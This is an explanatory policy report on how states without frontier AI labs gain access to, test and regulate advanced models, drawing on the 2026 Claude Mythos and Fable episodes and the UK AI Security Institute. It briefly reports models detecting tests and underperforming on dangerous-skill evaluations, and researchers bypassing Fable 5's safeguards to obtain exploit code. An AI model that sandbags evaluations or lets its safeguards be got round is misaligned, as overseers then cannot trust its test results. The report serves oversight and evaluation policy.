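# Capacity of governments without frontier labs to assess and regulate advanced AI

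## What a government needs in order to judge an advanced AI model

An advanced AI model is a computer program that developers train on huge amounts of text, code, images and other data until it can do many kinds of work, such as holding a conversation, writing software or carrying out a long task with little supervision. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. Over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, and most governments have to oversee that use without a frontier lab in their own country.

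Almost all the leading models come from two countries. In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted 59 notable models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", so these figures probably overstate how widely the ability to build the strongest models has spread. The American lead over China is narrow. Stanford HAI, in *Inside the AI Index* (2026), put it at 2.7% in March 2026, with a model from the American company Anthropic in front. The United States also hosts 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, while China hosts 15% and all other countries 10%. A strong position elsewhere in the industry does not make up for this. The Dutch company ASML dominates the world market for the machines that print the most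 advanced chips, but the Netherlands has no frontier lab.

### How testers examine a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations are a fixed list of questions, like a school exam, while others give the model a task to complete in a simulated computer system. Red teaming is a type of evaluation in which people try to make the model misbehave. Some governments have set up bodies to run evaluations and study the risks. These bodies are generally called AI safety institutes, though their official names vary.

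Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. A model that fails to find the flaw in a program when asked once, in one sentence, might succeed if it could run the program, make fifty attempts and work with its safeguards switched off. A low score can therefore mean a weak model or weak testing, and somebody who sees only the score cannot tell which. According to the UN panel, models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then perform below their real ability on tests of dangerous skills. High scores can mislead too, because a model may have memorised the answers from its training data. Many tests have also become so easy that a very capable model and an even better one get the same mark.

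Much of what outsiders learn about such tests comes from system cards, in which developers report their own tests of a model and the safeguards they applied. These documents can be detailed and honest, but the companies that write them also sell the models.

How thoroughly an outsider can check a developer's claims about a model depends on whether the model is open-weight or closed. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and test the model if they have enough computing power. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers use it over the internet. To test a closed model before release, an outside body needs the developer to grant it pre-deployment access.

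### Five steps from a model to a regulatory act

To act on a model, a government has to get through five steps: access, testing, interpretation, decision and enforcement. To see how it can fail at each one, suppose the telecoms regulator of an East African country wants to know whether a new chatbot will write convincing mobile-money scams in the main national language. The UN panel gives a similar example, an AI-powered scam in East Africa that runs through mobile-money platforms in local languages. It also notes that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English.

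The regulator first needs access to the model. It can buy a subscription, but then it sees only the finished product with the filters on, and the developer may suspend its account if it repeatedly asks for scams. Some checks require access to the model's internals. For example, researchers can train a classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest, but if the model is closed, they can do this only if the developer gives them access. A developer may also keep a model off the general market, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April 2026.

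A regulator that gains access to a model still has to test it, and there may be no test for a risk such as mobile-money fraud in a local language. If staff run an English test through translation software and ask each question only once, they may record a refusal where a patient fraudster would rephrase the request and might get an answer. Evaluators are moving from fixed quizzes to better tests, in which the model has to act in a live environment, but these cost money to build, and the UN panel observes that few organisations have invested enough to do so.

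A regulator might instead skip testing and rely on the system card, where the developer reports that the model refused 99 of 100 requests for help with fraud. An official without the background would take this as good news, but a trained reader would ask what language the requests were in, how many times each was tried, and whether the figure describes the model alone or the product with its filters. If all 100 requests were in English, the figure has almost no bearing on the regulator's question. This failure of interpretation is probably the hardest kind to notice from inside, because the official has read the document and believes the matter is settled.

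A government that interprets the evidence correctly must still decide what to do. In the imagined country, the telecoms regulator has power over networks, the central bank over mobile money and the data protection authority over personal data, but no one has power over the model itself. The three offices pass the file among themselves until the developer replaces the model with a new version. There is also no agreed standard for the decision. Frontier developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves, with no outside check. The UN panel calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

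Finally, the government has to enforce its decision. A regulator can order a developer to fix a model's safeguards in the national language or withdraw the product, but a developer with no office, staff or assets in the country may simply not reply. If the model is open-weight, the order would not work even if the developer wanted to obey, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded or see what they do with them. A closed model can be shut off, but the developer controls access, and a country whose hospitals and banks have come to depend on the model may be more afraid of losing the service than the developer is of losing the customer.

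A government can meet some of these needs by renting computing power and passing laws. But it cannot buy permission to examine a model if the developer refuses, and training people to interpret evaluations properly takes years.

### Learning from tests that others have run

The cheaper alternative is for a government to read the results of tests run by others. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) examined the same idea in companies. In *Absorptive Capacity*, they argued that a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially, which they called absorptive capacity, depends largely on what the firm already knows. They drew partly on psychology research, which found that students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. The prior knowledge that matters ranges from a shared vocabulary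 to the latest developments in a field.

Several of Cohen and Levinthal's conclusions are discouraging for a small ministry. They held that a single "gatekeeper", an expert who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues, may not be enough, because the colleagues also need some background of their own, and that this arrangement works worst when technology changes quickly and unpredictably. They also doubted that an organisation could simply buy expertise by hiring consultants or new staff, because much of what an expert must know to be useful is specific to the organisation and largely unwritten, and new technical staff take a long time to fit in.

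They use the term "lockout" for the risk that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up. The firm cannot recognize the signs that the field has become important, and the longer it waits, the more it must spend to reach a given level of expertise. It needs some absorptive capacity to judge the value of acquiring more. By the same reasoning, if nobody at the telecoms regulator would question the figure of 99 refusals in 100, the regulator has no obvious reason to hire somebody who would.

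Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms, and applying their argument to states is an analogy they did not make. A ministry can misread a technology for years without the financial losses that might alert a company to its mistake, which if anything makes lockout more likely. In their model, a firm's own research adds nothing to its ability to learn when outsiders can absorb the knowledge without special expertise. Similarly, if someone published assessments of AI models that a lay official could safely act on, most of the argument for national expertise in reading them would no longer apply. That seems some way off, because today's tests are easy to misread.

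States can also openly rely on one another's assessments, which competing firms mostly cannot do. Medicines regulators do this routinely and call it reliance. Under the World Health Organization's definition, given in *WHO Good Reliance Practices* (Azatyan, 2020), a regulator may give significant weight to an assessment by another authority or trusted institution when it reaches its own decision, but it remains independent, responsible and accountable for that decision. Reliance is needed because about a third of the world's national medicines regulators have limited capacity to perform their core functions. For vaccines, the responsible authority, usually in the country that makes the vaccine, tests and releases each batch, and the WHO recommends that receiving countries do not repeat the release. The European Medicines Agency also assesses medicines meant for markets outside the EU, weighing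 benefit against risk for the patients who will take them, while the receiving country's regulator still makes the decision.

A state that relies on another regulator's tests must still interpret the results, decide what to do and enforce its decision. It also needs a trustworthy regulator to rely on. A vaccine-producing country has one, with a laboratory and legal powers. For frontier AI, the UN panel finds no standardised, independent assessment comparable to those for medicines or aircraft, so assurance of safety rests largely on developers' goodwill. A government that takes a system card at face value is trusting the developer, which is much weaker assurance than relying on another regulator.

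### How capacity is distributed

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel in 2025 to give governments a common evidence base. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations (2026), which released the panel's first report on 1 July 2026. "Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise" to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in their governance, the panel says. It adds that most member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions. In the UN's own news coverage, Dickinson's *AI explained* links this dependence to developing countries, but the panel's wording also covers rich ones.

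The finding is an expert judgement, given without a number or a list of countries. The report represents a broad consensus, and the panel's members need not endorse every point. The panel also states that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid technological change and adapt their rules to it, which supports the finding. It cites a UN count of 118 countries outside the major discussions on AI governance, but whether a country takes part in those discussions is poor evidence of whether it has expertise.

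In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which tried to measure how ready 24 countries are to deal with frontier AI. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the programme behind the study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference's own staff, and the listed experts and contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax, all of which develop AI models. China is one of the 24 countries, so the writers were assessing their own government. They published no overall scores or ranking.

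The researchers worked from public documents such as laws, official announcements, standards catalogues and technical reports, with a cut-off at the end of August 2026. For each country, they answered 130 yes-or-no questions, grouped these into 22 indicators, and gave each indicator one of five grades. The top two grades mean "relatively stable arrangements". Thirteen of the countries are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income, and three are lower-middle- or low-income (Egypt, Ethiopia and India).

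| Area | Share of ratings in the two top grades |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% |

The results suggest that, across the five steps, governments have moved further on rules than on the means to apply them. More than half of the countries have stable arrangements for laws and policies, and about two-thirds have them for setting standards. Fewer than 40%, or at most nine countries, have stable arrangements for adversarial testing and related evaluation work. Only five have them for controlling how AI systems go into use, and fewer than 30% have them for an indicator that includes cross-border enforcement. Part of the gap may reflect what each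 grade requires. A country can earn credit for a national AI standard by adopting an international one word for word, which takes far less expertise than attacking a model and reporting the results.

Even the low figure for testing probably overstates what governments can do. The World Internet Conference counted results from any domestic institution, so a country can get a top grade for the work of its companies and universities even if its government employs no testers. The sample also includes the United States and China. If both are among the nine or fewer, as one would expect, then at most seven of the other 22 countries are. France, Germany and Italy each get credit for EU law, so the same rules are counted three times. The researchers also chose countries partly for the availability of public information, so the countries that have done the least are probably missing from the sample.

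Public evidence can also understate a government's capacity, because a security service that tests models in secret leaves no public trace. The researchers warn that failing to find evidence of an arrangement does not prove that it is absent. Documents can show that a regulator exists and has issued guidance, but not whether anyone on its staff could spot what is missing from a system card. None of the 22 indicators separately measures whether foreign developers let a government test their models, which is the step that a state without a frontier lab controls least.

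## Claude Mythos in 2026: governments facing a model they could not test

In April 2026, most governments had no way of testing a new model that, according to its developer, could find security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said that the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to release the model generally. Instead, it gave access to organisations that would use the model to repair important software, in a programme also called Project Glasswing.

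Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers. It described three that had since been fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. The third was a chain of flaws in the core of Linux that turned an ordinary user's access into complete control. For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that lets an author prove later what a text contained without revealing it now. That was responsible, since details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers, but outsiders could check only the examples Anthropic had picked.

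The reasons for restricting access were also about security. The same skill can be used to find flaws for repair or for attack, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that would reliably block the dangerous uses. It wanted to give defenders a head start before other developers caught up, which in June it expected to happen within 6 to 12 months.

The launch partners were mostly large American technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, as well as the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), US government agencies had access, while most other governments and central banks did not.

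### What the other governments had to go on

Britain was an exception because its AI Security Institute had access through its own dealings with developers. In April the institute published its test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which any government could read. It used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The institute also simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

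The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, because its simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. A central bank therefore could not use these results to judge whether its own defences would hold. Scores were also still rising when the model reached the institute's limit on how much text it could process, so a higher limit would probably have produced higher scores.

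The evaluation governments read in April seems to have described a weaker model than the one already in use. In April the model failed a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder reported that a newer version later solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies this newer version as the one Anthropic had been giving to Glasswing partners since 7 April, and distinguishes it from a weaker early version.

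Epoch AI, a research group, published its review of the public evidence on 11 June. It combined about fifteen tests and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a known flaw), with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Sceptics had argued that the model was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some were relying on tests of the early version, which was about level with GPT-5.5, and others on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

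The model's practical advantage in finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. This is weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim than it appears, because Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, as its predecessors had been, and that its advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered.

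Finance ministries and central banks relied largely on talking to each other and to Anthropic. In mid-May, Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. On 19 May, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors agreed that their experts would exchange more information, according to the *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026) from Japan's Financial Services Agency, which supervises the country's banks. Three days later, the agency asked banks to treat such models as a matter for top management and to consider shutting systems down if nothing else would stop an attack, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026).

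The Japanese regulator gave this advice before it had access to the model, which was reasonable because preparing managers for a serious attack makes sense whether Mythos Preview was slightly or vastly better than earlier models. But a government deciding how much to spend on emergency repairs, or which systems to protect first, would have needed to know how much better the model was, and the best public estimate came two months after the announcement.

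### Japan, South Korea, the EU and India seek access

Japan got access through the US Treasury. Satsuki Katayama, the finance minister, who also oversees the Financial Services Agency, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 12 May. She said that day that the American government had built up an understanding with the leading AI companies and would share what it knew. She later disclosed that Bessent had also told her Japan would have the model within about two weeks. Her remarks are in a series of transcripts, each titled Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026).

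On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. Katayama told reporters that they included the Japanese government and some banks, which she declined to name. Japan had in effect obtained a private company's product by asking the US Treasury for it. In the Financial Services Agency transcript, Katayama calls the arrangements contracts between private parties, with no payment by her government, but she also describes the US government as taking a leading role. She supposed that Washington had first had to settle questions of defence and classified information.

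On 2 June, Japan had permission to use the model but had not started working with it. Katayama said only companies such as Microsoft or Apple could do all the testing themselves, so the banks would need the outside specialists who had built their systems. During the wait, Japan had prepared a working group, due to launch on 14 May, in which banks, technology companies, the government and the Bank of Japan would develop a common view of the threat. It was also already working with GPT-5.5.

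This access was meant for finding weaknesses in Japanese systems, not for evaluating the model. A bank that scans its own code learns a lot about the code but learns only incidentally what the model could do for an attacker. Still, the scanning helped Japan in a way that waiting for American companies to fix their products could not. Katayama noted that Japanese institutions run a relatively large share of their systems on their own premises, and a foreign software company is unlikely to check those systems. She hoped the work would also produce defensive methods that the rest of the country could use.

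South Korea joined in the same expansion. The South Korean members included Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency, according to Herald Business.

The EU also had to negotiate for access, despite its legal powers over AI developers. Anthropic offered it access in early June after weeks of talks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The invitation went to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which still had to arrange secure access before it could use the model. Anthropic required every new member to meet its security standards first, presumably because anyone who broke into a member's account could use the model.

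Indian firms and authorities also asked for access. Anthropic gave the number of countries in its June expansion but did not name them, so it is unclear from the announcement whether any Indian organisation received access.

### The export-control letter and the shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, with much stronger ones, went on general sale. A week earlier, the company had written that no developer it knew of, itself included, had safeguards robust enough to release such capabilities to everyone. To explain what had changed, Anthropic said that the US government, the British institute and private testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of dangerous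 abilities at once. Most governments had no way to check this claim themselves.

Three days later, on 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter did not give specific details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users, including Americans.

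The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. It also says that Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration with eight other models, including older and less capable ones, and that all of them succeeded. If that is correct, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic was an interested party, but a competent national team with access to the Amazon report could have checked this claim, because it concerned models already on the market.

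No foreign government had a formal role in the decision. The Commerce Department published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. It also went beyond its own earlier reading of the law. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had held that using cloud software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that rule to require a licence for every foreigner. An American customer with employees in Canada sued.

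For some days, governments seem to have been unsure what access they had lost. Anthropic named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and said its other models were unaffected, which suggests that Mythos Preview, the model Japan had received, was still available. In the Financial Services Agency's record of a 16 June press conference, a questioner told Katayama that the Japanese government and some banks could still use the technology. But Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reported that the controls had halted South Korea's part in the programme, and quoted a science ministry official who was still establishing the facts two days after the order. Chatham House writes that the EU also lost its access, though ENISA may not yet have had any.

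American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, from the licence requirement for that model. Anthropic said the exemption covered a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. It did not extend to Fable 5. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The Commerce Department's testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

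*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Lutnick confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and Anthropic announced that day that access to Mythos 5 was restored. On 30 June, however, it had still been working with the US government to readmit its international partners, and the 1 July notice does not mention them. Anthropic also promised American agencies earlier access to future models, staff to work beside their testers and computing power for their research, but the same announcement contains no such promise to any other government.

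### Evaluate, contain and operate

*Sovereign by necessity?*, by the Surrey researchers Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), draws a lesson from these events for what it calls dependent states, meaning more or less every country except the United States and China. These states cannot realistically train frontier models. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual unit at the frontier, costs three to five billion dollars by the paper's rough order-of-magnitude estimate, and the spending needed to keep up grows every year. The paper argues that dependent states most need the capacity to evaluate, contain and operate whatever models they can obtain. Containing a model means limiting what it can reach and being able to notice when it goes further. Operating one includes keeping an open-weight model on domestic machines, ready to take over if a foreign service disappears.

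| What a state can build | What it involves | Indicative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic operation of models | Computing infrastructure to run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control of data and rules | National control over data, and legal power to audit systems in use | Modest, mainly legal and institutional |
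| National models | Adapting open-weight models to national languages and needs | Under ten million dollars per model |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing, and training people to run and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

The case supports much of this. Japan had permission to use Mythos Preview before its banks and their suppliers were ready to start, and ENISA had an invitation before it had secure access. Even a generous developer could not have supplied what they lacked. Anthropic's security requirements also called for some ability to contain the model, so a state without it would have been refused access regardless of its diplomacy.

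Evaluation protected a country less than the argument might suggest. Britain had tested Mythos Preview and helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before release, but British users lost Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski recognise this, describing Britain's remaining exposure as chiefly diplomatic rather than technical, and they extend that conclusion to dependent states in general. That generalisation seems hasty. Britain's problem is mainly diplomatic because it has already built the capacity to test models, and a country with no testers would have had both a technical and a diplomatic problem in June.

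The open-weight fallback is harder to judge, but it was a poor replacement for Mythos at writing exploits. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July, after the shutdown. On a test of 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap would have been somewhat smaller for ordinary customers. The best earlier open-weight model scored even lower than Kimi K3.

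Defenders, however, mostly need to find and repair flaws, and Epoch AI could not establish how far ahead Mythos was at those tasks. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. A state using an open model might therefore do better at defence than the exploit scores suggest, but it would probably need more human experts to weed out false alarms, because part of Mythos's strength was that it could prove a flaw was real by exploiting it. To run Kimi K3, the state would also need substantial hardware, since the developer recommends at least 64 AI chips.

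One objection to the argument is that the June shutdown was an aberration. It lasted less than three weeks, and the models had been out for only three days, so few hospitals or banks can have come to depend on them. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that they are generalising from a single case, but reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. Their reply is persuasive about the risk of another shutdown, but it gives little indication of how much harm a longer one would do, since none has happened yet.

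To reduce the diplomatic exposure, they propose that dependent states negotiate standing assurances, alone or in groups. These would include published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. Japan had the closest arrangement to this. The questioner on 16 June said Katayama had posted after the shutdown that the understanding between the two finance ministries had not changed. But when she announced Japan's access, she had described that understanding as a commitment Bessent made at a meeting, and cited no written terms.

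## The British AI Security Institute and its access to American models

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, dealt directly with Anthropic to get access to its Mythos Preview model, while Japan had to go through the US Treasury. The institute tests many American models before they go on sale, and governments without testers of their own can use the results it publishes.

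When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, the institute was the only body outside the United States with access to the model to judge its safety, according to the think tank CEPA. The institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, and CEPA writes that governments, companies and researchers depend on the results. CEPA's article is openly admiring, and its author held a Google policy fellowship while Google was among the companies whose models the institute tested. But nobody seems to dispute that the institute leads its field.

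Britain is a borderline case among states without a frontier lab. Google DeepMind is based in London, and the institute recruited some of its first staff from the company, but Google owns it, so the final say over who sees a new model probably lies in the United States. To access models from OpenAI and Anthropic, Britain needs permission from abroad, as almost every other country does.

### How the institute tests a model

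*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the AI Security Institute's method for evaluating models as it stood before February 2025, and some details may have changed since.

Testers start with a risk model, which describes how an AI model's abilities could lead, step by step, to harm such as an attack on critical infrastructure. They use it to decide what to test and whom to imitate. If they are worried about an inexperienced attacker, they write prompts as a beginner would.

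Much of the work happens before the institute receives the model. Staff write the tests, measure how people and existing models perform on them, and draft the report, including the kinds of claim it will make. Reviewers approve all this in advance. The institute compares the practice to preregistration, in which scientists commit to a method before they see any data. Preparing early saves time when a release is close, and it should make it harder to pick out the most striking results afterwards.

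Testing then goes through up to three tiers, and a worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next.

| Tier | Main methods | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes with trials of whether people do a task better with the model's help | Several weeks |

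The weak point of this plan is the first tier. Automated tests give little confidence that they have drawn out a model's full abilities, so a dangerous model might score too low to trigger a closer look. The institute calls this an open scientific question. It also admits that it is far from being able to claim that its elicitation comes close to what a determined attacker would achieve.

The institute does not certify models, because it considers the science too young for an independent test to give confident assurance that a system is safe. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports its more recent view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The second view concerns methods for making models safe rather than tests, but both are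 reasons for a foreign ministry not to treat a British evaluation as proof that a model is safe.

The institute's choice of tests also reflects British priorities. It concentrates on the most capable models and the most serious harms, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and systems that act without supervision. It has also looked at criminal misuse, but a telecoms regulator worried about mobile-money scams in an East African language would probably find nothing it could use directly.

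### What the agreements provide

To find out what a model can do, the institute wants access to both the version customers will get and a version the developer has trained to be helpful without refusing harmful requests. It also wants to turn safeguards on and off, train the model further on particular tasks, talk to the developer's engineers and see the developer's own test results. The institute considers all of this necessary for good testing, but an agreement with a developer may not provide all of it.

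According to CEPA, the institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test models before release. The agreements are voluntary, and the institute cannot order a company to act on what it finds. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute also has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that changing this would take legislation.

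Developers often act on the findings because they learn about weaknesses before their customers do. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have let users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that OpenAI fixed them all before the release. The fixes benefited people in every country where GPT-5 was on sale, whether or not their governments had read the institute's work.

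The institute cannot publish everything it learns because its files contain developers' commercial secrets and instructions for getting models to give harmful help. It limits access to named groups of staff and uses code names for each main company and each pre-release testing exercise. It also keeps part of its method from developers, who could otherwise prepare a model for the test. Foreign governments therefore presumably see less detailed reports than British ministers can request. The institute's testing software, Inspect, is much easier to share because it is free and open-source. Several other national institutes already use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

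### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 1 September, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. According to its *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, went only to vetted users. Jones (2026) relayed a Financial Times story in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reporting that the company had bypassed the British testers for the first time.

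Anthropic had announced that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 for the time being, and that it was working with the American government to admit more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The British Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to collaborate closely with developers, including Anthropic. The institute tested OpenAI's new Astra model that same week, so it still had access to at least one American developer's models.

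On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier.

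All the sources for the White House request are anonymous. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) identifies Politico's sources as a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September. The request almost certainly happened, since officials from both countries described it. It is less certain that the request explains Anthropic's decision at the start of the month. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied, and Anthropic and OpenAI both declined to comment.

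The American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. That is reasonable, and Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Mythos Preview for the same reason. But Britain is an odd country to exclude on those grounds because it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the institute, told the Guardian that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If Irving is right, keeping a model from the British testers removes only a small part of the risk.

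The official also said that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute had previously helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before that model's release in June, and had tested Astra in September. Both cases fit the official's account if American agencies had finished their own tests first, but no public record shows whether they had.

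On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) without confirmation from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, none of whom had immediately responded. Butcher (2026) also draws on the Telegraph in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, and credits the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Neither article gives the administration's reason for the reversal.

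Butcher's version lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could see again. Earlier reports mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic. If the longer list is correct, the American government was able to interrupt a London-based company's cooperation with a British agency, and hosting the lab gave Britain little protection.

### The American testers

The institute's American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Under its old name, the center signed a memorandum with the British institute, and the two began testing models together. The center is the natural choice for the American review, although the September reports do not say which agency would do the testing.

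An executive order of June 2026 dealt with voluntary testing before release, and CEPA dates a classified benchmarking process to the same month. The testing may not be fully voluntary in practice. The same government had sent the export-control letter that led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models for every customer, and a developer with that experience might not feel free to refuse a request. This is an inference from the order of events, since neither company has explained its actions.

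The secrecy of the American process matters more to other countries than its legal status, because a foreign ministry cannot rely on an assessment it is not allowed to read. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that Washington alone would review frontier models, and growing concern about how little was public on the administration's AI security framework.

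### What other countries lose

A finance ministry that wanted to assess Mythos 5.1 in September had to start from Anthropic's system card. The card reported that the model had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any Anthropic had released. It also stated that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic held this second judgement "with some uncertainty". It had also raised its estimate of the risk that the model's own behaviour would cause catastrophic harm, from very low to low.

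The ministry would have had some outside evidence. METR, an independent American research group, had tested the model, and Anthropic reported that METR's findings agreed with its own on how far the model could speed up AI research. That evidence did not cover the claims about weapons and hacking, which a finance or security ministry would most want somebody else to check. The ministry could also have tested Fable 5.1, but only with its filters on, so it could not have checked those claims properly.

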